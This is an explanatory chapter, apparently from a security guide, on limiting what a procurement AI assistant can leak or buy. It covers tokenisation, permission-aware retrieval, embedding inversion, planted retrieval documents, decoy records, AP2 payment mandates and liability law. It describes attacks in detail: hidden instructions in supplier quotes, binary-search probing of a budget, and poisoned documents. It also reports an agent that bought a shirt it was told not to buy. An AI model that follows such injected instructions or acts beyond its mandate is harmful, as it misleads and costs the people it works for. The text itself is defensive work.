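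**Leaving documents out of the index.** The firm must keep some information that the assistant does not need to search. For example, it can store sealed bids in a folder that the indexing software has no permission to open until the deadline passes. This is safer than labelling the bids and relying on the software to skip them. In January 2026, Microsoft identified a bug that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were apparently unaffected and that a fix began to reach customers in early February.

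No attacker was involved, and Microsoft stressed in a statement in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that nobody gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see. That is reassuring when an employee reads her own drafts, but less so if an outsider hijacks her assistant, because the labels were supposed to keep those drafts out of the assistant's reach.

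When a document has to stay searchable, software can replace its sensitive values with random stand-ins, called tokens, before indexing it. A bank account number in a contract might become ACCOUNT_K7Q2, with the real number stored in a separate database that the model cannot query. Payment software looks up the real number when it needs it. PCI DSS accepts tokens as one way to make stored card numbers unreadable.

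The token that replaces a sensitive value must be random. If the software computed it from the account number with a public formula, an attacker could run every possible account number through the formula until one produced the token. Tokens work best for values with a predictable format. Software that replaces account numbers will probably miss a manager's comment that the firm "could go up to fifty".

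Hiding a value from the model is not enough if the model can run unlimited checks against it. Suppose the assistant cannot read the budget but can call a function that returns whether a given total is within it. A hijacked assistant could try $50,000, then $75,000 or $25,000 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Finding a budget below $100,000 to the nearest dollar takes at most 17 checks, because 17 yes-or-no results can distinguish 2¹⁷, or 131,072, values. Ordinary code should therefore allow only one check for each genuine quote.

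**Searching with the employee's permissions.** If the assistant searches with a login that can read everything, a trainee can learn about sealed bids by asking it. The search should cover only passages that the person asking may read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the drawbacks of two simple ways to do this. The firm can search a single index and discard forbidden results afterwards, but most of the computation then goes into passages the employee may not read. If she may read 5% of the passages and these are evenly spread, the software must fetch about 200 results to find ten she may read. Alternatively, the firm can build a separate index for each role, but it must then store six copies of a passage that six roles share.

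Many systems instead attach a list of permitted readers to each passage and check it during the search. Whichever design the firm chooses, ordinary code should decide who can see each passage. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a language model as the filter on invented data and reached 85% accuracy, which the paper describes as too low for a firm to deploy.

An employee's permissions are still too broad for many tasks. Copilot searched with the employee's own permissions in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and the attacker benefited from all of them. The head of procurement may be entitled to open every contract the firm has signed, but an assistant comparing laptop quotes for her does not need them. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends checking the purpose of a request as well as the identity behind it. The searchable material is then the overlap of two sets:

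{what the employee may read} ∩ {what the task needs}

The same proposal sets out what to log for each decision: the query, the user or agent, the documents and their versions, and the reason for allowing, refusing or redacting. After an incident, the firm can use this log to work out which documents the model received.

**Fetching single fields when needed.** A tool can return one field from a structured record instead of the whole record. To ask about delivery, the assistant needs a supplier's contact address, but not its tax number or payment history. Code should also tie each lookup to a purchase request, so that an assistant handling the laptop request can look up only the three suppliers that quoted. Without that limit, a hijacked assistant could go through the supplier numbers one by one and, at one lookup per second, copy all 50,000 contact addresses in about 14 hours. Once the step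 is finished, the software can remove the field from the model's input, as context minimisation does with the wording of a request.

Deleting old records on a schedule limits how many the assistant can search. If the 50,000 supplier records had built up evenly over five years, keeping only the latest year's would cut the upper bound from $5,000,000 to $1,000,000. The firm may have to keep old invoices for tax purposes, but it can move them to an archive that the assistant cannot search. Deletion also has to cover the copies: the passages in the index, their embeddings, the agent's saved notes and the logs of earlier conversations.

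Together, these measures might leave the laptop assistant with the following:

| Information | Treatment | What a hijacked assistant could still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' bank accounts | Tokens, which only payment software can exchange | Meaningless tokens |
| The $50,000 budget | Only ordinary code reads it | Whether each of three quotes is within budget |
| Sealed bids | Outside the index until the deadline | Nothing before the deadline; afterwards, the prices, if one model reads all three quotes |
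| Supplier contacts | One field for each supplier on the request | Three addresses |
| Past laptop contracts | Searchable for laptop purchases, for one year | Last year's prices |
| Sign-in codes | No access to the approver's inbox | Nothing |

Sealed bids remain a weak point because the assistant must eventually compare them. A supplier could send a revised quote after the deadline and include instructions telling the assistant to reveal the other suppliers' prices. The map-reduce pattern prevents this because each copy of the model reads only one quote.

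### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can often reconstruct a text's wording from its embedding, a list of, for example, 1,536 numbers, because the embedding preserves much of the text's meaning. A firm that deletes its original passages and keeps only the embeddings may therefore still expose sensitive data. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, a method that exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages in its best reported setting.

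*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial models. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can use the embedding model that produced it. One trained model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker converts the guess into an embedding and measures its distance from the stolen one, and a second trained model uses the difference to revise the guess. Elaasar and Lopes allowed up to five revisions and tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. They counted a match when every character was correct, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

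| Embedding model | General instructions recovered | Health-related instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Even when the wording was not exact, the reconstructions were close in meaning to the originals. The attack also requires only modest computing power, since training both models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five professional graphics cards.

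A note such as "The budget for 40 laptops is $50,000; do not tell the suppliers" falls within the tested length. It is less clear whether an attacker would recover the figure, because Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how well their method recovers numbers or names. A reconstruction that gives the budget as $30,000 would mislead a supplier. They also trained each model only once, and the health questions may have been easy to recover because many of them share phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Short snippets of program code were the hardest to recover.

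The attacker's need for the right embedding model gives a firm only limited protection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes newer attacks designed for attackers who cannot query that model or collect many matching pairs of text and embedding.

Disguising the numbers in an embedding is hard because the search still has to work on them. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) discusses a scheme that multiplies every embedding by a secret number *s*. An attacker can cancel *s* by dividing each embedding by its own length, since *s***v** ÷ |*s***v**| = **v** ÷ |**v**| for any positive *s*. Adding random noise is another common defence, but it distorts the meaning that the search depends on.

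Nouyep and colleagues tested stronger schemes, some of which rotate the embeddings differently for each group of users. A rotation **R** leaves similarity within a group unchanged, because (**Rq**) · (**Rd**) = **q** · **d**, but a search by one group rarely finds another group's documents. The schemes separated the groups well, but a user who obtained a few hundred pairs of original and rotated embeddings could learn to reverse the transformation and recover the rest of the original embeddings. Such pairs should be hard to get, and in the test the user obtained them by colluding with the company hosting the database. The schemes can supplement ordinary access control, but the firm cannot treat the transformed embeddings as encrypted.

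The vector database needs the same protection as the documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists authentication, permissions, encryption, audit and backup, and notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication at all. It also argues that embeddings of personal data remain personal data in law. If so, a supplier's request that the firm erase a contact person's details would also cover the embeddings.

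### Planted documents

Keeping sensitive data out of the retrieval corpus does not stop an attacker from adding false information to it. Outsiders who can get a document into the corpus can influence what the model reports without asking it to disclose anything or even giving it an instruction. A fake test report stating that supplier B's laptops overheat could steer an order to supplier A, even if the corpus contained no confidential information.

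PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, was the first systematic demonstration of an attack using planted documents. *TRIS* (2026) explains that each planted document has two parts: text that makes the search select it, and text that leads the model to the attacker's answer. In the simpler version of the attack, the first part repeats the question the attacker expects someone to ask. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. If a search returns five passages, five planted ones can fill the entire result.

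Newer work tries to do more with less. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows the attacker only one document for each question. For that to work, the search has to retrieve the document and the model has to adopt its claim despite the genuine passages beside it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieval)

A firm can reduce either probability. Filtering for suspicious wording is a weak method because attackers write planted documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out. Restricting who can add to the corpus lowers the chance that a planted document is retrieved, however it is worded. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted material can persist across queries and sessions, so one overlooked upload might affect every laptop purchase until someone removes it.

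Anyone can send an email, so attackers can easily use email to get text into the material a model searches. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a preview setting, off by default, that lets administrators keep external or untrusted emails out of the material Copilot draws on. Turning it on would also block the route that EchoLeak used, if the setting classified the attacker's email as external.

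A purchasing department needs some documents from outsiders, such as quotes, but it can keep them in a separate collection and label each passage with its origin. Claims about a competitor should count for little unless the firm's own records support them. If the report about overheating laptops came from supplier A, the approver's screen should show that next to the claim. The firm's repair log would be better evidence, as long as neither the assistant nor the suppliers can write to it.

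### When less data makes the assistant less useful

Restricting data can make an assistant less useful. Without last year's delivery records, it cannot warn that the cheapest supplier was late twice, and if it ignores external email, it cannot find a revised quote sent that way. Reddy and Gujral accept that keeping outside messages away from Copilot would make it miss relevant information.

How much a firm loses by removing documents depends on the task, and the firm can measure it. It could run 50 completed purchases in a test copy, once with the full corpus and once with the reduced one. If the recommendations differ in only two cases, someone can identify the documents responsible and restore them. For the laptops, a single field giving each supplier's late deliveries in the past year might replace hundreds of emails about late vans.

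Some questions need the whole collection, such as how laptop prices have changed across all 50,000 suppliers. Ordinary code can calculate the answer and give the model only summary figures. Even these can reveal individual bids when the group is small. A supplier that bid $1,240 and learns that the average of two bids is $1,210 can work out that the other bid was 2 × $1,210 − $1,240 = $1,180. The code should not report averages for such small groups.

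For open-ended research on confidential records, the firm can set up a separate assistant that reads no outside text and cannot send data out, which avoids what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An analyst could then search every contract, while the assistant that reads quotes keeps its limited access. The firm would have to run two systems and copy some information between them, which may not be worthwhile if its records are mostly public catalogue prices.

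### Marker records

A leak can go unnoticed because copying data leaves the original in place. Some leaks can be detected with marker records, which are invented entries that no legitimate process uses, such as a fictitious supplier with its own email address. If a message arrives at that address, someone has probably copied the record. Using a different address in each database and document collection shows where the copy came from.

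Code can also search outgoing messages and web requests for the markers and block any that contain one. An attacker can defeat this by telling the model to disguise what it sends, for example by spelling it backwards. A message to the marker address reveals the leak however the data got out, but only after the thief has used that address.

If *m* of *N* records are markers and a thief copies *n* records at random, the chance that the copy includes at least one marker is roughly

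1 − (1 − *m* ÷ *N*)ⁿ

With 50 markers among 50,000 records, a thief who takes 1,000 records has about a 63% chance of taking at least one marker. With 150 markers, the chance is about 95%. A thief who takes only three records has less than a 1% chance in either case, so markers are much better at revealing bulk theft than the theft of one sealed bid. An empty mailbox also doesn't prove that nothing has leaked, since a thief may never write to the suppliers on a stolen list.

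To detect a leak of a single fact, the firm can plant a false version of it in the document collection. A decoy memo might give the budget for 40 laptops as $46,360. If a supplier then quoted exactly that total, or $1,159 per laptop, the buyer would have reason to investigate, although the match could be a coincidence. The decoy should not affect the order, because the purchasing rules use the budget from the approved request. The assistant might still repeat the false figure to an employee, so the firm should use decoys sparingly and tell the approver about them.

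The purchasing check must also reject the fictitious suppliers' numbers, or the assistant might order laptops from a company that does not exist. To test the alarm, the firm should use a test copy of the system and add a passage to a quote that tells the assistant to send every supplier's address to an outside mailbox. If a marker arrives in that mailbox, the firm should find out why an assistant buying laptops could read that record, and remove the access before trying to make the model more resistant to such instructions.

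## Letting an agent buy within limits set in advance, and who is liable

The head of procurement can also give her approval before the assistant has found anything to buy. She sets terms, such as 40 laptops of a given model for at most $50,000, and the assistant may place any order that meets them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, specifies how buyers, sellers and payment companies could handle such purchases.

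In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that this version added support for purchases made while the user is away, and that its number marks it as a pre-release. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop the protocol further, so details may change.

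### The signed records in AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent may search, compare and fill a basket, but the companies that supply the goods and release the money check digitally signed records before they act. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If someone changes the record, the signature no longer matches.

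The user gives permission on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls and that must not involve a language model. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card or account details. The seller has a payment processor, which collects the money. These parties exchange four kinds of record:

| Record | Contents | Who checks or issues it |
|---|---|---|
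| Checkout Mandate | The basket: items, quantities, prices and seller | The seller checks it |
| Payment Mandate | The amount, the payee and the card or account | The credential provider, the processor and any card network check it |
| Checkout Receipt | Whether the seller accepted the basket | The seller issues it |
| Payment Receipt | Whether the payment went through | The processor issues it |

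Older articles use different names for the mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the first version, which had separate intent, cart and payment mandates. In version 0.2, the Checkout Mandate replaces the intent and cart mandates.

When the user is present, a purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs it.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the basket and the payment. She confirms both, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the two mandates.
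3. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase only.
4. The seller compares the Checkout Mandate with the basket it signed, then asks its processor to collect the money.
5. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. It and the seller then send their receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the signed basket, so an agent with permission to pay for 40 laptops cannot use it to pay for a different basket. The commit adapter in *Guarded Commits* similarly refuses an order that differs from the approved one.

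### When the user is away

To let an agent buy in her absence, the user signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket. They also specify the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. Once the agent finds a basket that seems to meet the conditions, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key. The seller and the credential provider receive both versions and use ordinary code to check that the closed mandates comply with the open ones. If they encounter a condition they don't recognise, they must treat it as failed.

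For the laptops, the conditions might be:

| Condition | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Items and quantity | Exactly 40 of one model | Seller |
| Sellers | Suppliers A, B and C | Seller and credential provider |
| Amount | At most $50,000 | Credential provider |
| Payment method | The firm's purchasing card | Credential provider |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 | Both |

The first condition requires the quantity to match exactly, so the agent could not order 400 laptops, buy 39, or split the order between two suppliers. The second condition rules out a payment to a stranger. A seller that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs can require her to come back and confirm the purchase herself.

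Splitting the mandates also helps keep the budget private. The seller receives the Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider receives the Payment Mandate, which contains the $50,000 limit. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a supplier that processes its own payments might learn the limit in time for the next order.

Some of the protection depends on the company that runs the agent. The agent drafts the conditions, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how it works out what the user wants. If the employee has pasted a supplier's email into the request, the draft could specify 400 laptops, and only the person reading the trusted surface could catch the error. The rule against using one open mandate for two baskets also relies mainly on the agent's compliance. AP2 suggests having ordinary code control the agent's signing key, and credential providers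 may reject a second basket but do not have to. Without either safeguard, the firm could end up with 80 laptops.

### Caps and recipient lists

A wallet or card issuer can enforce simpler limits without the seller's cooperation. Circle, whose agent wallets hold digital currencies tied to the dollar and the euro, documents caps per transaction, day, week and month. A wallet with no custom limit can move up to 100 USDC (about $100) a month. The owner can also list permitted or forbidden recipients. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm any change to these rules, but this protects the owner only if the agent cannot read that inbox.

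According to the documentation, Circle applies the rules only to requests that pass through its own systems. If the wallet's owner has already allowed another party to withdraw money, that party can do so outside those systems without a check. A global cap does not restrict which programs on the blockchain the agent may call, so Circle recommends adding a list of approved programs on every network the agent uses.

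| | AP2 mandate | Wallet caps and lists |
|---|---|---|
| What code can check | Items, quantity, seller, amount and dates | Amount, recipient and the programs called |
| Who has to take part | Seller, credential provider and processor | The wallet company |
| 400 laptops for $50,000 from supplier A | Blocked | Allowed, if the cap is $50,000 |
| 40 laptops for $50,000 from a stranger | Blocked | Blocked by a recipient list, allowed by a cap alone |
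| Evidence afterwards | What the user allowed, what was in the basket and what was paid | A payment and the rules in force |

The third row would be a very good deal, but it shows that a wallet has no information about goods. The same wallet would pay supplier A $50,000 for 40 boxes of printer paper. A firm that uses only a wallet still needs purchasing rules to check the order against the request.

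### What a firm gains from permission in advance

Some purchases cannot wait for an approver. AP2's documentation gives the examples of buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The laptop firm's head of procurement might be on a plane when the firm wants a refurbished batch that is likely to sell within the hour.

The firm also knows the most it can spend. AP2 lets a user permit repeated payments, with a limit on each one and a budget for all of them together. If the agent may make *n* payments of up to *a* each within a total budget *B*, then:

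largest possible spend = min(*n* × *a*, *B*)

If a mandate allows twelve monthly payments of up to $1,000 but sets a total budget of $5,000, the agent can spend at most $5,000, even if an attacker controls every choice it makes. The budget only works if the party checking the mandate keeps a running total of earlier payments.

Giving permission in advance also removes the need for routine approvals, which people tend to grant without reading once there are many of them. One careful decision about the terms for buying a year's printer paper may protect the firm better than fifty routine approvals. The head of procurement can also set those terms before she sees any supplier's text.

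### What can go wrong within the limits

Terms that are clear to a person may be hard to check. In AP2's ticket example, the buyer asks for seats close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is a number, but someone has to turn "close" into a list of acceptable seats. If the model does this, it decides what "close" means, and the seller's check will confirm only that the tickets are on the model's list.

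The user may also change her mind. Suppose the firm freezes hiring on Wednesday and now needs only 25 laptops, but the permission to buy 40 runs until Friday. The assistant finds a good offer on Thursday and buys all 40, and every signature is valid. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry, notifications, and a way for the user to manage active mandates. The firm should also link these mandates to its purchase requests, so that changing a request cancels any mandate based on it.

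Finally, a purchase can meet every condition and still be unwanted. The laptops might arrive with the wrong keyboard layout because the permission listed a model number that covers several layouts. A hostile quote could also steer the agent away from the cheapest offer. AP2's standard conditions cannot express "the cheapest of the three", because no seller can check what its competitors offered. A misled agent can therefore waste $2,800 on the laptops, the same loss that the firm's purchasing rules allow. AP2 acknowledges that prompt injection may lead to poor choices and relies on the conditions to limit the damage.

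Consumers appear cautious for similar reasons. In research reported in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent shop and pay.

### When the person has really decided

When the head of procurement gives permission in advance, she makes the final decision only if her terms settle the important questions. The firm can test this by writing down the worst purchase the terms allow and asking her whether she would approve it.

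| Terms set in advance | What the model still chooses | Worst permitted result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of one model from supplier B at $1,180, by Friday | The hour of the order | The order she described | The person |
| 40 of one model from A, B or C, at most $50,000, by Friday | Supplier and price | $2,800 too much | The person, if she accepts that loss |
| "Suitable laptops for the sales team", at most $50,000 | Model, number, supplier and price | $50,000 of laptops nobody can use | The model, within a cap |
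| Anything, at most $50,000 a month | Everything | $50,000 of unwanted goods every month | The model, within a cap |

In the last two rows, the head of procurement has decided how much the firm can lose and left the purchase to the model. That may be sensible for $100 of stationery. For larger amounts, she should narrow the terms or approve the finished order.

She must also set the terms herself. If the assistant reads the quotes, drafts conditions that only supplier A can meet and asks her to approve them with a fingerprint, she is approving a choice the assistant has already made. She must be able to withdraw her permission too, so that cancelling it on Wednesday stops Thursday's order.

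### The dispute over who bears the loss

ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by AI agents on 22 September 2026. The banks worry that the technology is moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The risks they list include agents that type customers' card details straight into websites or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to be more open about how agents decide.

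PYMNTS reports that the banks also complained of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of disputes processes that leave out some of the companies involved. Banks have a commercial interest, since they handle many of the disputes and lose business when agents use other ways to pay. But regulators have raised the same problem. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, counts consent, disputes and liability for errors among the biggest issues. *HSBC joins Asia AI payments group on liability rules* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that current rules in much of the Asia-Pacific region do not make clear who is responsible when an agent pays outside its mandate.

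Better records do not settle who is liable. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), an article by Aashis Luitel, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's record shows an order through the user's account, the agent company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The purchase goes through because the user granted access to the account weeks earlier, and the retailer cannot know that the new instruction is narrower.

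If every company used AP2, the retailer in the shirt case would receive no valid mandate and would have to refuse the purchase. AP2 would help less with the wrong keyboards, because the mandates would prove that the user had permitted the purchase. AP2's designers aim to give payment networks evidence for their own liability rules, and the specification does not cover dispute resolution. Card companies do not yet routinely exchange such evidence. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for card companies to see what a consumer authorised.

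Some companies have offered to cover certain losses. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* describes a money-back guarantee that protects merchants against risks specific to agents. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that currently protects cardholders against incorrect purchases by AI. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, believes that banks otherwise treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility. A firm should therefore check what its card and wallet contracts cover before it relies on a refund.

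### Contracts made by software in the United States

American law has long allowed software to commit its user to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to records without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which applies nationwide, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

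An order for 400 laptops that leaves the firm's system under the firm's login will probably count as the firm's order. An instruction in the assistant's prompt never to order more than 40 won't help the firm, because the supplier never saw it. The 1999 act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool whose user answers for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the law. Courts have decided few cases about language models, so some uncertainty remains.

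The firm may still escape the contract under the general law of mistake or fraud. If the supplier hid the instruction to order 400 in its quote, the supplier caused the error and the firm has a strong case. If the model added a zero by itself, the firm would usually have to show that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the order would be unconscionable. A supplier that had just quoted for 40 machines might well have reason to know that an order for 400 was a mistake.

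Section 10 of the 1999 act offers a more dependable remedy, but the firm has to arrange it beforehand. Two parties can agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a mistaken order that the procedure would have caught. The laptop firm could agree with its suppliers that they will confirm any order above $50,000 by phoning the head of procurement. A supplier that ships 400 laptops without calling would then bear the risk that the order was a mistake.

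Section 10 also lets an individual undo a mistake made while using someone else's software, such as accidentally entering 400 in an online shop that offers no chance to correct it. The right covers only mistakes made by people, so it would not help a firm whose own AI assistant entered the number.

### Consumers have protections that firms lack

Much of the public advice on shopping agents is for consumers. ConsumerAffairs, for example, recommends paying by credit card and keeping a copy of the instructions given to the agent. Keeping the instructions is also useful for firms, but the laws a consumer can rely on in a complaint often do not apply to firms.

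In the United States, federal law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers out of a personal bank account. The limits generally do not apply if the consumer gave the person who made the transfer access to the account and had not yet told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. How courts will apply this exception to an AI agent is unsettled, but the exception is consistent with Painter's warning. The federal limits do not cover business accounts. For transfers between businesses, state law usually leaves the loss with the firm if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm had agreed to. If the laptop assistant uses the firm's valid login to send $50,000 to a thief, the bank has probably met those conditions.

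The European Union lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so a person whose agent bought the wrong shirt can often send it back. But a firm whose agent ordered 400 of the wrong laptops has only the rights in its contract, which is another reason to stop a bad order before the agent places it.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company can also be liable for what its model tells customers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused him the refund.

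Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

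The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The case concerned a negligent statement, so it does not establish that a chatbot can agree to a contract. Even so, a firm that stops its refund chatbot from sending money can still owe a refund because of a reply the chatbot gave. It would be safer for ordinary code to insert the refund policy into the reply word for word, and for the model only to identify which policy the customer is asking about.

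### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output.

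These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is safety-related AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. The second is systems with uses listed in Annex III of the act. Ordinary purchasing is not listed, so Article 14 does not cover an assistant that compares laptop quotes. The list does include systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, help decide on promotion or dismissal, or assess individuals' creditworthiness. The San Francisco shop's agent, which recommended dismissing a late employee, would probably be covered if the shop were in the EU. The act makes a few narrow exceptions for minor supporting tasks, but not for systems that profile individuals.

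These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may make such decisions when a contract requires it, when a law permits it or when the person has explicitly consented. If it relies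 on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The most important court case for a process designer concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. Without this ruling, nobody would have been answerable under Article 22, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision maker and the bank could not have explained the score.

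The ruling also applies outside credit. If a model ranks job applicants and a manager interviews the top five without looking at the others, the ranking may legally be the decision, even if the manager signs off on it. European data protection authorities also expect human reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and do not accept token review. The judgment sets no percentage above which following a score makes the score the decision, but a firm can record how often its reviewers depart from the model's recommendations. If reviewers have rejected only 2 of 1,000 recommendations, the firm will struggle to show that they were making the decisions.

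Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not normally cover a decision to buy laptops from one company instead of another. It may still cover some of the same purchasing department's decisions, such as when a model decides whether a sole trader, who is legally an individual, can have credit. Refusing a customer a $40 refund is unlikely to be significant enough, but closing an account that a person depends on for income might be.

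| Process | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering laptops from a company | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Refusing an individual a small refund | Does not apply | Usually does not apply |
| Assessing a sole trader's credit | Applies from December 2027 | Applies if nobody makes a real decision |
| Ranking or rejecting job applicants | Applies from December 2027 | Applies if nobody makes a real decision |
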